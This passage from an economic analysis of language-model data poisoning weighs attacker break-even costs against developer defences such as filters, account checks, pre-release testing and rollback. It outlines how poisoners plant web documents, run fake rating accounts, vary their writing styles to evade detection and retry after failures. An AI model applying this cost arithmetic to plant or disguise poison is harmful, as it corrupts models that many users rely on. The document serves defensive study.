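| $500 | $1.00 | $1,000 | $8,500 |
| $500 | $0.10 | $250 | $1,000 |

As long as a placement costs $1, the break-even value can't fall below $833 a month, even if agents do all the preparation for free. An attacker who has reduced both costs could lower the break-even value from $250 to $167 by having an agent test each release and place a fresh set of documents after every failure, provided that the attempts succeed or fail independently.

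Filtering becomes more effective when agents cut only the fixed cost, because filters force the attacker to place more documents and placement then makes up most of the attacker's cost. The new filter quadruples the break-even value at the original costs, but multiplies it by 8.5 when the fixed cost is $500 and a placement still costs $1. If placement gets cheap as well, the developer would need a filter that catches about 96% of the poison now getting through to raise the break-even value from $250 back to $2,500.

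### Smaller targets and personal attention

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models change which targets are worth attacking. In the paper's simple formula, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. Human attackers concentrate on software with millions of users, because a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. A language model that finds simple flaws at low cost makes less popular programs profitable to attack too.

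Poisoning has a similar long tail of subjects. In the earlier example, a planted recommendation needed 5,000 users a month to earn $2,500. With a break-even value of $250, it needs only 500. Few legitimate pages cover a product that so few people ask about, and the developer is unlikely to test the model's answers about it. Retrieval manipulation also gets cheaper, however. The cheapest GEO subscription breaks even at an estimated $347 a month today, but its sellers can use the same agents to lower their prices.

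Carlini's team also expects attackers to tailor their demands to each victim. Ordinary ransomware locks everyone's files in the same way, whereas a language model could search them for blackmail material. This would weaken the limit that Herley found for scams that rely on personal correspondence. If a victim who pays brings in nine times the cost of a wasted correspondence, pursuing everyone is profitable only when more than one person in ten would pay. If an agent did the writing for a tenth of the cost, the threshold would fall to one in 91. A criminal could then poison a chatbot to send people to a fraudulent adviser without first selecting the most gullible.

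So far there is little sign of such a transformation. Hughes, Collier and Thomas, writing ten months later, found that AI had intensified existing criminal services without changing how the business works. Carlini and colleagues thought some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but expected falling prices to change that.

Agents also don't solve the problem of finding buyers for a poisoning service. They can write sales messages, but the seller still can't prove that an attack on the weights worked. Convincing reports of success are now easy to produce, and a buyer who knows this has less reason to believe them. The Russian operators in OpenAI's report used ChatGPT mostly to write to their superiors, and NPR says they took credit for some events they hadn't caused.

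### Cheap content and small audiences

The music service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025 (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). If both figures held at the same time, legitimate streams of AI tracks could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

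Part of the reason is that Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI tracks by August 2026 and removed them from its recommendations. Even so, small amounts of AI music reach many people. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57% of people have fully AI-generated tracks in their playlists, although 74% of streaming users think they have none.

Propagandists have had similar trouble finding an audience. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps them produce more content but doesn't help them distribute it, which is the main challenge. OpenAI (2025) described a campaign with an AI newsreader whose 50 YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views, and found no sign that anyone had shared them or that the media had picked them up. The Iranian operators of 2026 also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. Their articles did better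 because some of the outlets had large audiences, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI's investigators concluded that the two campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

Advertising data gives a different impression. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports figures from DoubleVerify, an advertising measurement company. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the number of websites with low-quality AI content rose more than fivefold and traffic to them quadrupled. Monthly requests for advertisements on such pages grew about 4.5-fold, from 184 million in January to 834 million in September. These sites evidently get visitors, but the average site gets at least a fifth less traffic than a year earlier, and a request for an advertisement doesn't prove that a person was looking at the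 page.

A small audience matters less to someone who poisons weights than to a propagandist, because a crawler can collect a page that nobody reads, and the model's users then become the audience. The poisoner still has to get the page past the filters. Retrieval manipulation depends on sites that chatbots treat as reliable, so it faces more of the distribution problem Nimmo described. The growth of AI-made pages may also hurt poisoners, because it gives developers another reason to discard machine-written text.

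### What developers gain

The same Carlini paper compared a conventional scanner with language models at finding passwords and other secrets in half a million emails from Enron, an American energy company. The scanner cost $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, but over 30% of the items it reported were not passwords. A language model found over 600, and more than 95% of its reports were correct. Searching the emails with the cheapest models cost $60 to $100. At those 2025 prices, reading 10 million documents of similar length would cost $1,200 to $2,000, compared with $5 million for human reviewers at the 50 cents per document assumed earlier.

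A planted opinion is harder to recognize than a password. The earlier tests on fine-tuning data included an AI judge, and most of them found no poison. People aren't necessarily better. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that they correctly identify images from recent AI models 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with 71% for images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney. In Deezer's blind test, 97% of people couldn't tell AI songs from a human one. Deezer's software does better by looking for signatures that music generators leave in a track. A similar text filter would catch many machine-written pages, but a lot of those contain no poison, and it would miss poison written by people.

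AI models can make false alarms less expensive to check. In the earlier example, people would charge $50,000 to read the 225 poisoned and roughly 100,000 clean documents that the filter flagged. A stronger AI model could read them for about $1,700, assuming they were the same length as Souly's documents and the price was $10 per million tokens. If it caught 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, people would have about 200 poisoned and 1,000 clean documents left to check, which would cost $600. This assumes that the filter and the stronger model make independent mistakes, but well-written poison that gets past one may well get past the other.

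Agents can also look for accounts that belong to the same person. Reading ten short conversations from one account costs 5 cents at the assumed price, less than the 29 cents the attacker paid for the account. But the developer has to read the honest accounts too, so if one account in 1,000 is fake, it spends $50 for each fake account it reads. It could reduce this cost by reading only accounts that voted on the same unusual subject.

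Attackers can use agents to give each account its own writing style and daily routine. That would weaken checks like the one that recognized Twitter sellers' accounts by their habits. But the accounts would still all have to vote for the same answer, and the attacker can't hide that pattern without losing votes.

Using a commercial agent can expose an attacker, because the provider can examine the conversations. Linvill told NPR that the Russian operators' use of ChatGPT as a shortcut helped get them caught. Most of the AI use that Hughes and colleagues found on criminal forums also involved mainstream products. An attacker can avoid this scrutiny by running an open-weight model on their own computer, but gives up some capability and convenience.

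### The same work at equal prices

The attacker needs to write about, discuss or test only one subject, whereas the developer has to cover all subjects. The table compares their costs at the assumed price of $10 per million tokens, and again after one 13-fold price cut, with an assumed 500 tokens per conversation or test answer.

| Attacker's work | Developer's work | Attacker's cost now | Developer's cost now | Attacker's cost after the cut | Developer's cost after the cut |
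|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write 2,500 documents | Read 15 trillion training tokens | $42 | $150 million | $3.23 | $11.5 million |
| Hold enough conversations for 2,000 usable votes | Read 10 million rated conversations | $21 | $50,000 | $1.64 | $3,850 |
| Compare two model versions on one subject | Compare them on 100,000 subjects | $7 | $700,000 | $0.54 | $54,000 |

The developer's costs are thousands or millions of times higher than the attacker's, but the developer gains more from further cuts in AI prices. The attacker already spends almost nothing on text and still has to pay for accounts and placements. Lower prices let the developer run checks that were previously too expensive. Reading the data once also protects against every attacker, so the developer doesn't pay again for each additional one.

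A developer can also read its training data for much less than $150 million by using a small model. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token, and training takes about six. If the reader has *M* parameters and the new model has *N*, reading all the training data once adds a share of

$$\frac{2M}{6N} = \frac{M}{3N}$$

to the computation needed for training. A reader with 3 billion parameters would add about a third of one percent to the training of a model with 300 billion. A reader as large as the new model would add a third. Developers can therefore afford to have a small model read everything, and use a large one for whatever the small one finds suspicious.

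AI agents probably help the attacker more at first, because they can do preparation that used to require an expert. After that, cheaper AI favours the developer only if AI readers can tell poison from honest text, and the evidence that they can is weak. Even affordable tests have trouble telling poisoning from chance. If the developer compared two versions of a model on 100,000 subjects, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, it would get about 5,000 false alarms. Running the full comparison in every cycle of a five-hour loop like Composer's would cost $3.4 million a day at the assumed price.

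Mistakes hurt the developer more than the attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker whose attempts fail 10% of the time loses only 10% of the value. A poisoner who needs 2,500 working documents, and whose agent writes 10% useless ones, can place 278 extra or have another model remove the bad ones first. If a developer's filter wrongly discards 10% of clean text, a 15-trillion-token training set loses 1.5 trillion tokens. If the filter misses 10% of the poison, 250 of the 2,500 documents get through, which is the full dose.

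## Which defences raise the attacker's costs enough

A defence raises an attacker's costs enough when the break-even value exceeds what the planted behaviour can earn. A smaller increase will do if the attacker has a more profitable way to reach the same customers. Suppose the planted behaviour would bring in *v* a month, and the best substitute would make an expected profit of *P*. With *s* for the success probability and *T* for the lifetime, as before, a profit-seeker has no reason to poison the weights as long as

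$$v < v^{*} + \frac{P}{sT}.$$

The small business that could make $1,000 a month through retrieval manipulation would prefer poisoning only if poisoning made it almost $4,000 a month, so defenders don't need to deter it further.

That protection lasts only as long as the substitute works. Under the earlier assumptions, a seller who could gain $3,000 a month by either method would make $15,160 in profit from six months of the cheapest GEO subscription and $1,500 from poisoning. If chatbots became good at ignoring planted pages, poisoning would be the seller's best remaining option. Developers who stop retrieval manipulation may therefore need stronger defences for their training data.

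For a government that wants influence rather than sales, the break-even value is the average cost of one month of working influence. If we assume the government is willing to pay $80,000 a month, a defence that raises this cost from $2,500 to $25,000 won't stop it.

Higher prices hardly affect activists with volunteers, who are limited instead by how many files they can supply. A filter that caught 90% of the files that now get through would raise the number Poison Fountain's supporters have to supply from about 16 million to 160 million.

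### Four changes to the base case

The table shows the monthly break-even value for attackers with different costs, after one change at a time. All the inputs are assumptions except the dose of 250.

| Effect of the defence | Base case | Fixed cost of $20,000 | Fixed cost of $500 | Fixed cost of $500, placements at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,500 | $7,500 | $1,000 | $250 |
| Placement ten times as expensive, or admission rate a tenth as high | $10,000 | $15,000 | $8,500 | $1,000 |
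| Lifetime of one month instead of six | $15,000 | $45,000 | $6,000 | $1,500 |
| Success probability of 0.05 instead of 0.5 | $25,000 | $75,000 | $10,000 | $2,500 |

The shorter lifetime always multiplies the break-even value by six, and the lower success probability always multiplies it by ten. The effect of more expensive placement depends on *w*, the share of the attacker's total cost spent on placement. Multiplying the placement cost by ten multiplies the break-even value by 1 + 9*w*, which is 2 for the attacker with a fixed cost of $20,000 and 8.5 for the one with a fixed cost of $500. This raises the break-even value more than the shorter lifetime does when *w* is above 5/9, which at $1 per placement means a fixed cost below $2,000.

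AI agents that do the attacker's preparation would therefore make filters and account checks more valuable relative to quick removal. If agents also make placement cheaper, the defences return to their earlier ranking, and even the strongest change in the table only brings the break-even value back to $2,500.

Nobody has measured the whole fixed cost. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) measured one part of it, the computation needed to choose which examples to poison for fine-tuning. This took about 76 hours on a graphics processor for one small benchmark. At an assumed $3 an hour, that comes to about $228, not counting the attacker's skill or labour.

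### Attackers who keep trying

The figures in the table are for a single attempt. If the attacker can see each failure and try again, testing before release loses its large advantage, because a lower success probability only means more rounds of placement. Cutting the success probability to a tenth then has the same effect as cutting the admission rate to a tenth or raising the placement cost tenfold. Each raises the base-case attacker's break-even value from $1,667 to $9,167, and the one-month lifetime raises it to $10,000.

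If the attacker carries on for years, the fixed cost becomes negligible and the break-even value approaches *cn*/(*asT*), or $833 a month. Cutting the poison's lifetime to one month then raises the break-even value to $5,000 a month, while each of the other three changes raises it to $8,333. Quick removal is therefore the weakest of the four defences against an attacker who will poison the model again.

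If each attempt has a 0.05 probability of success, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average. Those would take about four days if the developer retrains every five hours, and ten years if it retrains every six months. Retrying doesn't help if the same test catches the same backdoor every time.

Several mediocre defences together can raise the attacker's break-even value more than one good defence. Suppose a developer halves the poison's admission rate, the attack's probability of success and the lifetime of its effect. A single attempt now costs $10,000 and has a 0.25 probability of yielding three months' income, so the break-even value is $13,333 a month. With a single filter that catches 90% of the poison, it is $10,000 a month. The calculation assumes that the defences fail independently.

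The developer would need to combine strong defences to deter the government with $80,000 a month. Cutting the admission rate to a tenth and the lifetime to one month raises the attacker's cost to $60,000, which is not enough. Adding the lower success probability raises it to $600,000, which is enough.

### What the developer pays

These comparisons say nothing about how hard each change is to achieve. The evidence is uneven:

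| Effect | Main cost to the developer | Best measurement so far | Still an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dearer placement | Lost feedback from honest users | Phone verification raised the price of Google accounts 3- to 17-fold | That the increase lasts, and that web pages can become dearer too |
| Lower admission rate | Clean data thrown away | TraceGuard caught at least 90% of poison among captioned images and discarded up to 16.2% of clean ones | That a filter can do as well on web text |
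| Shorter lifetime | Monitoring, and training to repeat | None for a subtle planted preference | That anyone notices within a month |
| Lower success probability | Testing, and later releases | Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models | That it finds backdoors planted through web pages |

A defence can lower the accuracy of every model a developer applies it to, including the many that nobody has poisoned. Researchers usually measure this loss on poisoned models. *TARE* (2026) also applied eight defences to "twins", image classifiers trained in the same way without poison, and found that all eight lowered accuracy. Fine-tuning lowered a clean twin's accuracy by 0.13 points, compared with a reported 1.01 for the poisoned model. Another defence lowered the twin's accuracy by 2.70 points, compared with a reported 1.39, and a third ruined the clean models. The published figures can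 therefore be far too high or far too low for unpoisoned models, which are the ones developers have most often.

A less obvious drawback of training only on subscribers' ratings is that the model will improve mainly for people like them. This assumes that 5% of users subscribe.

Delaying a release also costs money. If we again assume that a new version is worth $1 million a month more than the old one, a week of extra testing costs about $250,000 per release. Cursor's loop produces a new version every five hours, so holding each one back for a day would leave users almost five versions behind.

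Removing poison by retraining can cost even more. The trade publication CSO quoted Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft as saying that training GPT-3 once cost "$16 million or something". That figure is old and rough, but it is more than 2,000 times what the base-case attacker spends. Restoring a clean checkpoint, if one exists, avoids most of this cost.

A developer can save money by running expensive checks only some of the time. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) offers a model for this, a game in which an attacker decides whether to attack and a defender decides whether to defend. The attacker's payoff is the chance of success minus the cost of attacking, and the defender's is the reduction in that chance minus the cost of defending. The paper leaves accuracy out of the payoffs because its defence hardly changed accuracy.

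Suppose that attacks succeed half the time without the defence and 5% of the time with it, that attacking costs 0.2, and that defending costs 0.09. (These numbers are assumptions, in units of one successful attack.) If the developer always defends, the attacker gives up. The developer then has no reason to keep paying, and once it stops, the attacker returns. In the only stable outcome, both sides act at random. The developer defends with probability

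$$\frac{0.5-0.2}{0.5-0.05} = \frac{2}{3},$$

which leaves the attacker indifferent, and the attacker attacks with probability 0.09/0.45, or 20%. Halving the cost of the defence would halve the rate of attacks without the developer defending any more often. A cheap defence deters people because they expect the developer to use it.

### Spending more than the criminals earn

Society spends far more on stopping some computer crimes than the criminals make from them. In *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012) estimate that the botnet behind a third of all spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million. Worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion, about 370 times the botnet's earnings. The paper's definition of defence costs includes the inconvenience of missing an important message that was wrongly filtered as spam.

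The cost of defence relative to the amount stolen differs greatly between crimes. For tax and welfare fraud, defence costs much less than the amount stolen. For payment card fraud, the two are roughly equal. For new crimes such as fake antivirus software, defence and indirect losses together come to at least ten times what the criminals earn. Anderson and colleagues blame this high ratio partly on borders, because police have little reason to pursue a foreign spammer whose victims are spread across the world. Every email provider therefore pays to defend itself against the same few gangs.

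*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) recommends spending less on prevention and much more on catching criminals. A 2019 follow-up, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found much the same pattern and repeated the advice.

Some of the figures are little more than guesses. The 2012 paper often estimates global figures by scaling up British ones by share of GDP, and one item of $10 billion is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Spammers earn so little partly because spam filters work, so the comparison doesn't prove that the filters waste money. Without them, both the spammers' income and everybody else's losses would be higher.

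Poisoning could produce an even larger imbalance. Having a large AI model read 15 trillion training tokens would cost an estimated $150 million, or 20,000 times the cost of the base-case attack, though a single reading would protect against every attacker. Anderson's advice to pursue the criminals is more useful against GEO sellers, who advertise openly, than against someone who poisons weights, because investigators may never discover the crime.

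### How much protection is worth buying

A developer should compare the cost of a defence with the loss it prevents, which may be far larger or smaller than the attacker's budget. The standard model comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. In simplified notation, a firm expects to lose *E* if it does nothing, and spending *z* on security leaves a share *r*(*z*) of that loss. The firm chooses *z* to maximize

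$$E\,(1-r(z)) - z,$$

so it stops when the next dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss.

For example, let the expected loss be $1 million and let *r*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *z*/*k*), with *k* = $250,000, so that the first $250,000 halves the loss. (The numbers are assumptions, and the formula is one of those that Gordon and Loeb analyse.) The best amount to spend is

$$z = \sqrt{kE} - k = \$250{,}000.$$

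A second $250,000 would prevent only another $167,000 of losses.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of formulas relating security spending to the probability of a breach, a firm should never spend more than 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%. They also found that the most vulnerable information isn't always the best place to spend, because it may be too expensive to protect. If a source that anybody can manipulate is too expensive to protect, a developer might do better to stop training on it.

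The University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) still presents the 37% rule as a general ceiling for budgets against AI-driven attacks. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) reports that mathematicians have extended the rule to many more formulas. But *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) constructs exceptions that meet all the original conditions and justify spending almost 50%. Relaxing one technical condition brings the figure close to 100%.

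The rule justifies very little spending on defence against a planted recommendation. In the earlier example, 50 people a month buy the attacker's product. Assuming each buyer loses $100, a base-case attempt causes an expected loss of $15,000, and 37% of that is $5,550. A hundred such attempts a year would justify spending at most $555,000, which pays for fewer than three specialists at an assumed $200,000 each. A backdoor that let criminals into thousands of companies' computers would justify far more spending.

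The model also leaves out deterrence, since it holds the probability of an attack fixed. Willemson points out that security spending also raises the attacker's costs, but leaves open how spending by the defender translates into costs for the attacker. The break-even formula gives a partial answer, though it doesn't fit Gordon and Loeb's assumption that each extra dollar of security achieves less than the one before. In the base case, a filter that catches half of the poison forces the poisoner to place twice as many pages, which raises the break-even value to $3,333 a month. A poisoner who could gain $4,000 a month would still go ahead. A filter that catches three-quarters raises the break-even value to $5,000, and the same poisoner would give up. Only the second improvement prevents this attack. The effect would be more gradual with many attackers who have different amounts to gain.

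### The case against robust training, and its limits

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that most companies should not pay for robust training, which makes the model itself harder to subvert. By the paper's figures, robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting model is usually less accurate. The paper also cites a survey in which only 6 of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to the work.

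Their model covers both kinds of cost. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of its predictions that an attacker corrupts, and *z* the accuracy that robust training gives up. If all errors cost the same, the ordinary model's error rate is 1 − *A* + *Ap* and the robust model's is 1 − *A* + *z*. Robust training is therefore worthwhile only if

$$z < A\,p,$$

even before anyone pays for the extra computation. If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attackers corrupt 1% of predictions, the robust one must be at least 94.05% accurate.

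A planted recommendation corrupts far fewer predictions than that. If it affects 5,000 of 100 million users, and each asks about as many questions as anyone else, *p* is at most 0.005%. A defence could then cost no more than 0.005 points of accuracy. Even the 0.13 points that fine-tuning cost a clean twin in *TARE* would be too much, unless an error caused by poison did about 27 times as much harm as an ordinary one. (Those were image classifiers, so the figure is only a rough guide.)

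Errors caused by an attacker are often more harmful than ordinary ones, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. A borrower who gets a loan by mistake may repay it, but a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. In the example with 1% of predictions corrupted, if an attacker's error does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, robust training is worthwhile even if it reduces accuracy by up to 47 percentage points. Whether it is worthwhile depends mostly on this ratio and on *p*, and nobody has measured either for poisoning.

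Raff's team put *p* at roughly zero for poisoning, which they say rests partly on their own judgement. They looked for real cases of poisoning by attackers with little or no inside knowledge, and found none that met their criteria. The campaigns against Gmail's spam filter suggest that their estimate is too optimistic, at least for systems that learn from feedback. Raff's team also argue that an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to put the effort into something else, but they first presented their case in 2023, two years before Souly's team showed that 250 documents can be enough.

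Defenders who reject robust training have other options. The paper recommends knowing who labels the data, signing each example so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and going back to older data after an attack. Its best example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned directly from Twitter users in 2016 until some of them taught it to write racist messages. Microsoft let Tay update itself without human approval. Having people review new data and each new version would have cost little compared with the embarrassment.

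### When one model serves everyone

The strongest reply to Raff's argument concerns models that many companies share. A defence is a largely fixed cost, whereas the loss grows with the number of users. Suppose that robust training costs an extra $1 million and half a point of accuracy, and that attackers corrupt 1% of the predictions of a model that is otherwise 95% accurate. Spread over 100 million predictions, the extra training costs one cent each, and it pays only if an error costs more than $2.22. Spread over 10 billion predictions, it pays if an error costs more than 2.2 cents. (All these figures are assumptions.)

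Companies that use a shared model can spend too little on defence if each makes this calculation separately. If 1,000 of them each expect to lose $2,000 from poisoning, none will pay $500,000 for a defence. Together they expect to lose $2 million, so under the 37% rule they could spend up to $740,000. Only the developer can buy the defence once on behalf of all of them.

Raff and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend robust models for governments, banks, and commercially successful companies whose models other businesses build on. The last group includes the developers of the big language models. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model because a firm facing ruin can't base its decisions on the average loss alone.

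A shared hosted model also helps the defender, because one rollback protects every user. Companies that have downloaded the weights or trained their own models from them would still have to replace their copies.

### Who bears the loss

A developer that pays for a defence doesn't necessarily bear the loss from an attack. If a poisoned chatbot recommends a useless wristband, anyone who buys it loses money. The developer loses something only if users find out, blame the chatbot and leave.

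In the example with an expected loss of $1 million, spending $250,000 was best for everyone taken together. A developer that bears half the loss would choose to spend about $104,000. One that bears a quarter or less would spend nothing, because even its first dollar would save it no more than a dollar. The University of Maryland researchers also attribute chronic underinvestment in security partly to costs that fall on customers, business partners and the public. They add that any security budget is hard to defend because a firm can't see the money it saves when an attack doesn't happen.

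A developer loses more when an attack is visible. Tay's messages embarrassed Microsoft within a day, and Gmail's users complain when spam gets through, so both companies had good reasons to act. A model's slight preference for one brand of running shoe doesn't embarrass its developer, so developers have the least incentive to look for the kind of poisoning that pays an attacker best.

Companies may also find it cheaper to shift a loss onto others than to prevent it. Reported losses from card fraud at British banks fell after 2008, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that part of the drop came from banks making merchants and cardholders pay. An AI developer could similarly shift losses onto users by warning them to check every answer.

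Competition between developers can lead to too little spending on defence or too much. Several developers may collect the same planted web page. If the largest filters its data well, planting pages becomes less profitable and its rivals benefit without paying, so each would rather wait for another to act. False ratings, by contrast, reach only the product the attacker rates, so a developer that makes its own feedback harder to poison may send the attacker to a competitor. It can then spend more on defence than the industry as a whole gains.
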